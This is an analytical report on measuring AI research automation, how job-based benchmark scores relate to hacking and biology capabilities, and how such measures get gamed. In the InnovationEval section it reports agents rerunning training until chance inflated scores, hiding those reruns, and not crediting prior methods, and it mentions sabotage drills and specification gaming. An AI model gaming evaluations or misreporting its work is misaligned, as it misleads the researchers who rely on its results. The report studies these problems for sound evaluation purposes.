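| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

Automating the last few tasks speeds up research the most. If automated work takes no time, going from 50% to 80% of tasks automated raises the speed of research from 2 to 5 times the original, and going from 80% to 95% raises it from 5 to 20 times. Someone who tracked only the share of tasks automated would see steady progress, while the speed of research rose slowly at first and then very quickly.

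A count of tasks also doesn't show how much time each one takes. If the 48 automated tasks used to take only 40% of researchers' time, making them ten times faster would speed up research by a factor of just 1.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a figure from Anthropic with the same limitation: people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in the research that Claude carries out. Those decisions could be the ones that take longest to get right or just formalities, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

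The formula assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before, but researchers can substitute one kind for another. If AI makes experiments quick to set up, a researcher can try ten ideas instead of spending a week working out which is best, and research speeds up by more than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out new work, such as checking the AI's output. If checking takes a tenth of the original project time, the 3.6 in the first example falls to 2.6. Time spent waiting for chips to finish an experiment belongs in the unchanged part, since faster coding doesn't shorten it.

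### What Anthropic's code output implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to a figure Anthropic had published. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa asked what speedup in research would be consistent with that increase.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. By the bottleneck formula, even instant coding could then at most double the speed of research. The formula also assumes that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and experimenting, so researchers would have no use for eight times as much code. Either they were producing a great deal of useless code, or the formula is too strict in assuming that extra code can't substitute for other work.

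Kwa therefore used a more general model, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. It adds a number, σ (sigma), for how easily coding and other work can replace each other:

uplift = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1 / (σ − 1))

An uplift of 2 here means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. When σ is 0, the formula for uplift is the bottleneck formula, and as σ approaches 1, it becomes s^p. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, so they code more when coding can replace other work and less when it can't. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code output would require at each value of σ.

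| σ | How much faster coding must be | Time researchers now spend coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No speed is enough | – | At most 2 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift depends surprisingly little on σ. If coding can't easily replace other work, coding must have become far faster to produce this much code, and researchers must have moved most of their time to other work. If it can, a smaller speedup is enough because researchers now spend most of their time coding. Kwa thinks a speedup above 23 times and a share of time spent coding below 17% are both implausible, which rules out values of σ much below 0.5.

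The estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1 with σ at 1. Some of the new code also does things that nobody would have bothered to program by hand. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that after allowing for both effects, real output might be only about 2.5 times what it was, which would make the uplift 1.6. AI may also speed up important code less than routine code. Kwa considers a case in which the gain for routine code is three times as large on a logarithmic scale. For example, developers might write routine code eight times as fast but important code only twice as fast.

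Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise in code output, because output went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, while newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them. This is a reasonable argument that wordiness isn't the main cause, but it is weaker against the possibility that much of the added code has little value, since people are more tempted to produce such code as it takes less effort.

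Even an uplift of 2.8 would speed up AI progress by a factor of less than 2.8, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' labor raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 with unchanged computing power makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's later assessment at Anthropic put the pace of capability gains at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

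The analysis requires only one item from a list of research tasks and a guess at how long that task used to take. One strength is that it turns a count of lines into an estimate of speed. But it can't show whether a model is any good at the rest of the job, because it assumes that AI doesn't help there at all.

### From engineering tests to whole projects

Early tests of AI research ability mostly left out that other half. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave agents seven research engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a chip, and compared them with human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21% of the available credit.

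Both sets of scores come from models that are long out of date, but the designs still show which parts of the job such tests leave to the agent. RE-Bench provides a problem and a way to score the solution. PaperBench provides the idea and leaves the agent to write the code and run the experiments. In Epoch's categories, the two tests cover much of Build and Run and hardly any of Decide. Chan and colleagues find the same imbalance in current evaluations generally, with most testing software engineering and few testing whether a model can come up with research ideas or choose between them. They add that benchmarks leave out the vague goals, messy feedback and coordination between projects that real research involves, so a rising score can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

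AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be automated first, calling it easier to automate than generating ideas. Most of them also predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly. Since then, models have improved a great deal at the work that is easiest to test, but it is hard to tell from benchmarks alone how far they lag at everything else.

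Recent models do well at one kind of research, optimizing against a fixed measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to a set accuracy as fast as possible. Anthropic's Fable set a new record, while the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments. Most of the older models' gains came from shortening the starting program's padded training schedule, which every run cut from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. A person had already decided what to improve and how to measure it, and each attempt could be scored clearly.

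### Epoch's test of inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models a whole research project instead. In their test, InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a training technique as good as one that people published recently and that the agent has never seen. It has to find an idea, program it, run experiments, interpret the results and try again.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). A model learning by attempting code or mathematics problems usually gets only a score for each attempt, which does not show where it went wrong. Many of these problems also produce written feedback, such as an error message. SDPO uses that feedback so that the model in effect teaches itself from its mistakes.

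Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure was 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both agents explained their new mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the older work behind them.

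A rater who saw only the write-ups might give these agents a 4 for communicating results. But a person would have to check every claim, which could easily take up the time saved in writing. Task-by-task ratings are likely to miss this kind of problem, because a fault in one task creates work in another.

The 15% doesn't measure how close Sol is to replacing a researcher, because Epoch compared Sol's result with a method that had already succeeded well enough to publish. Most human researchers given the same assignment would probably fall short of that method too. The test also covers only one innovation. It is fairly good evidence that these two models could not reliably produce strong training methods by themselves in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how much they could help a team that does.

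Newer models did better but didn't match SDPO, even though their training data probably included the paper, which left them less to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It did not acknowledge using the method, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave the text of the paper to Fable 5, which still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

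This seems to conflict with companies' reports that models already do much of this work. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol was given a fairly vague request and carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on its own. But training a model with methods that already work is a different job from finding a better method. A useful task list would rate the two separately, because Sol could deserve a 4 for the first and a 1 for the second.

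### Research that its own authors graded

Epoch's newer results show that models soon learn the answers to tests based on published research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using two research questions whose answers nobody had published yet. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, agents worked on the same questions as human researchers and wrote papers, and the researchers who knew each question best reviewed the results.

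The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways with different software, so it is less likely that one poor set-up caused the failures. A poor set-up can lower an agent's performance. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an unrelated puzzle test on which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

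The study comes from CRUX, the Princeton project that had an agent publish an iPhone app. According to MINT Research, its coauthors wrote down their predictions before the agents began, which makes it harder to claim afterward that any result was expected. The graders were the original authors, who could spot a shallow answer to their own question faster than anyone else but might also mark down a sound approach that differs from theirs. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the agents' logs, so others can check whether that happened. The study covers only two questions, so it provides little evidence about how often agents would fail.

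Its finding on engineering is more favorable to the models than Epoch's, since agents in Epoch's test had trouble getting even a known method to work. The two findings are compatible if engineering means different things in each. Getting a training method to perform as well as the best human version is harder than writing code, running an experiment and producing results, because a small mistake can remove the gain without causing an error message. Anyone rating the task "writing experiment code" would have to specify which of these they mean.

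In both tests, the remaining difficulty lay largely outside routine coding. Anthropic likewise described its research speedup in April 2026 as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment. Together with the bottleneck formula, this explains how AI can fail to complete a research project alone while research as a whole goes perhaps twice as fast. A failed shadow evaluation suggests that people are still needed, but research could become much faster before that changes, so the result offers little reassurance to someone worried about acceleration.

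### Measuring automation inside companies

Tests of AI working alone miss any gain that comes from people and AI working together. Chan and colleagues, who include a creator of Epoch's list, propose 14 metrics to capture it, mostly based on what happens inside AI companies. The metrics cover the extent of automation and its effect on the pace of progress and on oversight, meaning people's ability to understand and correct the research. The last column shows what a task list could contribute to each.

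| Metric | What it would record | What a task list could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research evaluations | How models score on work such as replicating papers or picking ideas | A view of which tasks have no test |
| 2. Comparisons with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform | A varied set of tasks |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often a company's checks catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Categories for reporting what the checks miss |
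| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Whether models tend to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Little |
| 5. Compute efficiency | How much less computing it takes each year to reach a given score | Little |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of work | The kinds of work to ask about |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run | Some of the decisions to track |
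| 8. Time tracking | How researchers divide their time | The activities to track |
| 9. Defect reviews | How often AI's work has faults, and when people find them | Types of work to sample |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | Little |
| 11. Headcount | How many researchers a company has, and how their performance varies | Little |
| 12. Compute use | How a company divides computing among research activities | Activity categories |
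| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Little |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Actions to include |

Staff surveys and time tracking would gain the most from a task list, because together they provide the numbers that the bottleneck formula needs. With several kinds of work, the formula becomes

speed = 1 / (p₁ / s₁ + p₂ / s₂ + …)

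Suppose researchers used to spend 40% of their time coding, 30% designing experiments and 30% on everything else. If AI makes coding five times as fast, makes design 1.2 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, research goes 1.6 times as fast. The average of the three speedups, weighted by the old time shares, is 2.7, so reporting the average would exaggerate the effect.

The time shares have to come from before AI changed them. In this example, coding would fall from 40% of researchers' time to about 13%. A company that has only current shares can still work out the speed, but it does need the weighted average, which is 0.13 × 5 plus the corresponding products for the other work, and again comes to about 1.6. Using current shares in the first formula, or old shares in the weighted average, gives the wrong answer.

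Self-reported speedups are the least reliable part of the calculation. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their tools were older, so the size of the error may be different today, but researchers may still misjudge their own speed. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. People may also stop reporting gains on a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. A fixed list would at least keep the task on the questionnaire.

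Comparing mixed teams with AI alone is a more objective check, though it takes a lot of resources. If people and AI together do much better than AI alone, people are still contributing something, but their contribution depends on the rules of the experiment. If people mainly review the AI's work, the result suggests that review still improves it, but if people and AI divide up the tasks and work separately, the result doesn't show whether review helps.

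Some of the measures in the table would work even if AI did research in a way that no list of human tasks describes. A sustained jump in compute efficiency would be visible however it came about, and so would a shift in spending from salaries to computing. But neither measure would show whether AI was the cause. Efficiency, for example, can rise without any help from AI, because of better data or larger training runs. Headcount is also ambiguous, because each researcher may become more valuable while AI still needs human direction, and companies could hire more people until shortly before they need far fewer.

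The companies hold most of this information, and some of it is sensitive. Records of AI's role in major decisions, for example, could reveal a company's strategy. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources, and Chan and colleagues recommend that they start with those estimates. For the more sensitive metrics, they want governments to set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

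## Do job-based scores reveal cyber and biological capabilities, or only general ability?

A model that gets better at office work usually gets better at programming, mathematics and science too. If its skill at hacking and biology also rises, a higher job-based score is a warning. This is the best argument for using occupational measures as evidence about danger, because it holds even when the tasks involve nothing dangerous.

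If job-based scores are informative only because scores on all tests rise together, any hard test would be just as useful. A job-based score is worth consulting only if an assessor can learn something from it about hacking or biology that they couldn't learn from a general score.

### One scale from many tests

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and the shared component behind this pattern is called the general capability factor. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed two public leaderboards, the larger with 1,232 models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, put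 the share at about 80% and found that three components together accounted for about 97%.

Epoch AI turns this regularity into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from a large, incomplete table of results. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable numbers if other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

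Suppose, with invented numbers, that two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160 and that α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability, C, of 150 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A second model scores 50% on both, and its best-fitting C is also 150, so the two models tie on the index. If the harder benchmark is a hacking test, the second model's hacking score is nearly twice the first's. In the index, that difference counts as noise, but a risk assessor needs to know about it.

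### How closely hacking follows other abilities

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extracted a general factor from ordinary capability benchmarks and compared it with dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, mostly tracked general ability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity also rose with general ability. This supports the argument for job-based scores as evidence of hazardous knowledge, although textbook knowledge alone provides little uplift.

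Tests that require a model to carry out an attack are more informative. Around the time of GPT-5, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for seven models on several benchmarks, including two hacking tests. CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications, and Cybench uses challenges from hacking competitions. The correlations below come from those scores.

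| | Correlation with CVE-Bench | Correlation with Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| The other hacking test | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Software repair scores predict CVE-Bench scores at least as well as scores on Cybench, the other hacking test, do. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, that counts against treating hacking as an ability separate from programming. It also suggests that a job-based test of software work could be a fair guide to hacking ability. A test of academic knowledge seems to be a poor guide, since all seven models scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro but between 16.7% and 73.5% on Cybench. The correlations are rough because there are so few models.

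Correlations from large leaderboards can also exaggerate how informative a general score is about the newest models. Leaderboards include everything from tiny models to the best available, and almost any test can separate those extremes. An assessor usually compares models that are all close to the top. A correlation of 0.9 across the full range would drop to about 0.53 among models whose standard deviation in ability is only 30% as large, assuming the scatter around the trend stays the same.

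### Kimi K3 at the office and in a simulated attack

Two tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, gave very different impressions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model met 51% of the grading criteria on AA-Briefcase, the testing firm's private set of office tasks that produce spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups. Only Claude Fable 5 scored higher, at 56%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.8%.

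CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of the same model, Kimi K3, that month and found it well behind the US models that are best at such work (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious outcome, while those US models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished six and seven times.

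Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better than earlier open-weight models but produced no verified solutions on the harder of two test sets.

Someone judging Kimi K3 by its office work would have wrongly expected it to be close to the best at hacking, and would have been less misled by its general score. Artificial Analysis found the model comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on its general index, but well ahead of Opus 4.8 on office tasks. In this case, adding the job-based score to the general one would have moved an estimate of hacking ability in the wrong direction. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the US models that are best at hacking may not be the ones that Kimi K3 beat at office work.

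Kimi K3's training may explain why its cyber results are weak relative to its job-based scores. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the weak cyber results fit the accusation. A model trained this way would learn most about the subjects those outputs covered. Anthropic's filters block many requests about hacking, so the outputs would probably contain much more office work than exploitation. If so, distillation can raise job-based scores faster than hacking ability, which makes the usual correlation between them less reliable.

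### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes closer to an experiment. It is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of task. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily with more post-training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the many the model practiced. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

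*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

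The released model's other scores also rose. The table combines Moonshot's hacking test with Artificial Analysis results reported in Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, and its Elo scores are based on comparing models' work in pairs.

| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
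| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 1,534 | 1,846 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | 58% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming with tools | 13% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 23% | 25% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Hacking | 58% | 95% |
| Moonshot's own test | Hacking | 33.3% | 81% |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 312-point lead means Kimi K3.1 Pro's work would beat Kimi K3's in about 86% of comparisons. Hacking improved along with programming and professional tasks, while academic and physics scores barely moved. Someone tracking GDPval-AA would therefore have had more warning of the rise in hacking ability than someone tracking the physics problems. The programming test would have given the clearest warning, which fits the pattern in CAISI's results.

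The same figures suggest that GDPval-AA can miss a large difference in hacking ability. Constantin and Maier report only hacking scores for the version without the cuts, so the effect of the cuts on other work is unknown. But Moonshot kept its ordinary coding tasks, and there is little reason to think that removing security material made the model worse at writing legal memos. If other work was unaffected, the two versions would get nearly the same GDPval-AA score, even though one fails twice as many hacking tasks.

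Removing data did little to separate hacking from general ability, at least this late in training. Moonshot made the cuts in training it added on top of Kimi K3, which had presumably already learned a good deal about security. The model still had an 81% success rate after a deliberate effort to lower it, which suggests that much of the skill comes from being good at software. Maier points out that 81% is high for a model that anyone can download, and that outsiders can't check a comparison made on a company's internal test.

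### One model, three classifications

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets separate capability thresholds for each kind of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August versions of the model, treats GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical capability, but below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reached the same three classifications in March.

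This split doesn't prove that dangerous capabilities diverge from general ability. A model with only one ability, measured by a single number like C on Epoch's scale, could also pass two thresholds and miss the third if OpenAI had set its self-improvement threshold higher than the other two. The classifications do show that nobody can tell from a general score which thresholds a model has crossed without first working out where each one lies on the general scale.

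Two models that rank differently on different tests would be better evidence of separate abilities. Sol is the stronger of the two GPT-5.6 models on most tests. It scored 54.0 to Luna's 44.1 on a benchmark of questions from clinicians, and it failed two of OpenAI's simulated network attacks while Luna failed five. But Luna scored higher on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed at each stage of creating a biological threat. This reversal is weak evidence because the scores count refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the models, so Luna may have refused more often rather than known more.

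OpenAI relied on general ability in one case, when it skipped self-improvement tests on the August models because Sol's results on several "intelligence evaluations" were similar to those of the July version, which was below the threshold. This is a reasonable shortcut for an update to an existing model, since most of the training is shared and the earlier version had been tested directly. It would be a poor way to clear a new model from another developer. Judging by its general score, for example, Kimi K3 would have seemed as skilled at hacking as models it may not have matched.

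### Lawful jobs and unlawful aims

O*NET describes lawful occupations, including penetration testers and microbiologists, but doesn't list what an extortionist or a terrorist does. Lawful and criminal work share many skills, so this omission matters less for knowledge than for the conditions in which someone uses it. A penetration tester works with the client's permission and within agreed limits, while an intruder has to avoid notice and may want to attack thousands of targets at once. No task statement describes avoiding notice or attacking at that scale.

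The UK and US institutes simulated a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. O*NET's single statement about gaining access could cover the whole route, but the simulation shows how far along it a model gets, and Kimi K3 typically got about halfway.

Purpose-built tests also have coverage gaps. UK AISI / CAISI note that their network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal. Completing the test shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has initial access, but not how it would do against a bank.

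The gap is wider in biology. O*NET's tasks for microbiologists include growing and identifying microorganisms, studying how they cause disease, testing water and food, and reporting the results. Trained people do this work in equipped laboratories. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a "novice" create a known severe threat. OpenAI expects a lack of hands-on laboratory skill to be one of the main obstacles for novices, so its four tests for that threshold concentrate on troubleshooting.

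| Test | What the model has to do | Threshold, from expert performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem | 31% | Both models above |
| Published protocols | Explain how to correct a procedure that went wrong | 54% | Both models below (Sol 44%) |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that outsiders rarely have | 80% | Both models above |
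| Unpublished protocols | Find and fix errors in procedures that experts wrote down for the test | 36.4% | Both models above |

Microbiologists do this kind of troubleshooting constantly, but a task statement about growing cultures doesn't list it separately. Exposure scores are lower for physical work, so microbiologists could have a low score even if a model did well on all four tests.

None of the four tests includes a beginner. They compare a model with experts, and OpenAI infers that if a model can diagnose failed experiments better than most experts, it could help someone with no training. That inference is plausible, but a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it too poorly for the model to help. A more direct test would have beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model and measure the difference. The existing tests are still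 much more relevant to the danger than anything O*NET lists, because they isolate the skill that beginners lack.

### What a job-based score adds to a general one

The value of a job-based score depends on how much it reveals about a dangerous capability after an assessor has taken general ability into account. Statisticians measure this with a partial correlation:

(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

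Here r₁ is the correlation between the job-based score and a test of the dangerous capability, r₂ is the correlation between the job-based score and general ability, and r₃ is the correlation between that test and general ability. In the invented example below, r₂ is 0.9 and r₃ is 0.8 for both kinds of job test.

| | Broad office test | Test of closely related work |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the danger test (r₁) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
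| Partial correlation | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Share of the remaining variation it explains | 1% | 25% |

The office test has a high correlation, 0.75, but adds almost nothing to a general score. The related test adds a good deal, though its correlation is only slightly higher. So a strong correlation between GDPval and a hacking test would not by itself show that GDPval is useful for judging danger.

This calculation can be done crudely for hacking with CAISI's seven models. With GPQA as the measure of general ability, SWE-bench Verified has a partial correlation of 0.81 with CVE-Bench and 0.58 with Cybench. A better general score would probably lower both figures, since GPQA covers only science. They still suggest that results on software jobs provide some information about hacking that a general score doesn't. There is no similar evidence for using job-based scores for biology. The closest candidates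 are GDPx's biology tasks, but safety filters stopped some models from attempting them.

Many general scores now include job-based results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the firm's Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations, including GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. An assessor who cites GDPval-AA as further evidence alongside the index is partly counting the same result twice.

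A broad job-based score therefore adds little if an assessor already has a good measure of general ability, unless its tasks come from the same line of work as the danger. Using either score to decide which models to test for hacking is also risky. Kimi K3's office work would have raised a false alarm and wasted some testing time, but missing a model that can hack is more serious. Among CAISI's seven models, the one with the lowest MMLU-Pro score had the second-highest score on Cybench and the second-lowest at repairing software. An assessor who ran hacking tests only on models that did well at other work would have missed it.

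## How easily can each kind of measure be gamed?

Comparing scores for office work with scores for hacking makes sense only if both are sound. A score can mislead if someone chose the measure or its wording to get the result they wanted, if a developer trained the model on the test or close copies of it, or if the model satisfied the grader without doing the work.

All of this can happen without bad intent, and it weakens the evidence as much as it would if done deliberately. A developer that trains a model on huge amounts of public text will include some test answers by accident, and a researcher who tries only one prompt never learns that another would have changed the result.

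### Exposure scores depend on who rates and how

Exposure scores are the easiest to change through the choice of method, because producing them doesn't require testing a model on any task. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the same instructions for rating 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. They also varied the instructions to see how that affected the ratings.

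| What changed | Effect on the level of exposure | Agreement on ranking (1 = same order) |
|---|---|---|
| The rating model | Share of jobs scoring above 0.5 runs from under 0.1% to 38% | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| The time saving that counts, from 25% to 50% | Share of jobs above 0.5 falls from 29% to 4% | 0.90 |
| The question, from probabilities for each label to a single label | Average score is 0.54, above the 0.29 to 0.46 that the nine raters gave | 0.57 |

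Someone could describe their methods truthfully and still produce an alarming headline by using a generous rater and a 25% threshold, or a reassuring one by using a strict rater and a 50% threshold. The order of occupations is harder to manipulate, so Henseke and colleagues use only rankings in their analyses.

Using rankings doesn't always stop the choice of rater from changing the conclusion. Henseke and colleagues studied job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, controlling for how easily people can do each job from home. They found a significant positive link between exposure and new vacancies with seven raters' scores, but a small negative link with the other two. A researcher with only one rater would have reported one of these results without knowing about the other.

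Replacing the rater with a newer version can also change the results. Different versions of Google's models disagreed about the ranking as much as models from different companies did. An index that switches to the latest model every year could therefore rise even if AI's abilities did not change, and a risk assessor might mistake the rise for progress. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), three raters ruled out similar shares of tasks as too physical, but one gave the remaining tasks an average score of 59.6 and the others about 52.

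The weights used to combine tasks leave just as much room for gaming. One example is the credit that the 2023 scores gave for software nobody has built yet. Henseke and colleagues also had to choose how to score the rest of each job, because their 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours. They assumed that the rest resembles the part covered. A job that scores 0.45 on the listed activities would score 0.15 overall if AI couldn't help with any of the remaining time, and about 0.82 if it could help with all of it.

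Henseke and colleagues tested how well each version predicted which workers reported using AI, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Their own assumption about the unlisted time scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for assuming no exposure in that time and 0.52 for assuming full exposure. The two extreme assumptions therefore predicted AI use less well, but this test doesn't show where "highly exposed" should begin.

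A developer can't raise an exposure score by training its model on the tasks. But the rating models were probably trained on the published debate about which jobs AI will affect. If all nine learned the same mistake, their ratings would agree and still be wrong, and averaging them would not correct the error.

### Job tasks that developers can study

Job-task benchmarks, unlike ratings, can be gamed by training a model on their tasks. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for GDPval's 220-task gold subset, so any developer can train on them. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work from the data company Mercor, is even more open, because the public copy of version 1.1 includes all 240 tasks and a reference answer for each. Its terms forbid using them for training, but outsiders rarely see what a developer trained on, so they largely have to trust developers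 to comply.

Mercor also sells training data, so a developer can buy training material from the firm that makes the benchmark. Mercor's paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 tasks built by the same network of experts that built the benchmark, and its *APEX newsletter* offers evaluations and training data in the same sales pitch.

Training a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's can raise its score. In Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), *Expert data drives model performance*, Mercor and a partner, Applied Compute, trained an open-weight model on 874 of Mercor's tasks. None of those tasks, or the fictional companies and files they used, appeared in the APEX-Agents benchmark. Before training, the model fully completed 3.8% of the benchmark's tasks on its first attempt. After training, the share nearly doubled overall and tripled in corporate law. A month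 later, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that training on almost 2,000 tasks had moved a newer version of the model from 17th to 4th overall and to first in corporate law.

Some of this was real learning. In one tax case, the original model assumed that payments to shareholders matched their stakes and wrongly cleared the company. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the arithmetic and found an overpayment, an improvement that a law firm would value.

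The higher rank would still mislead an assessor who took it to mean that the model had become more capable in general. Training on a few thousand legal and financial exercises gives little reason to expect a model to get better at hacking or biology. The result also shows that keeping the test tasks secret is only a partial defense, because training on similar tasks from the same source can raise a model's rank.

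Mercor has tried to measure the problem by writing new tasks for well-known public tests. The scores below come from its *APEX Benchmarks* and its ranking for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information online.

| Test | Model | Public version | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
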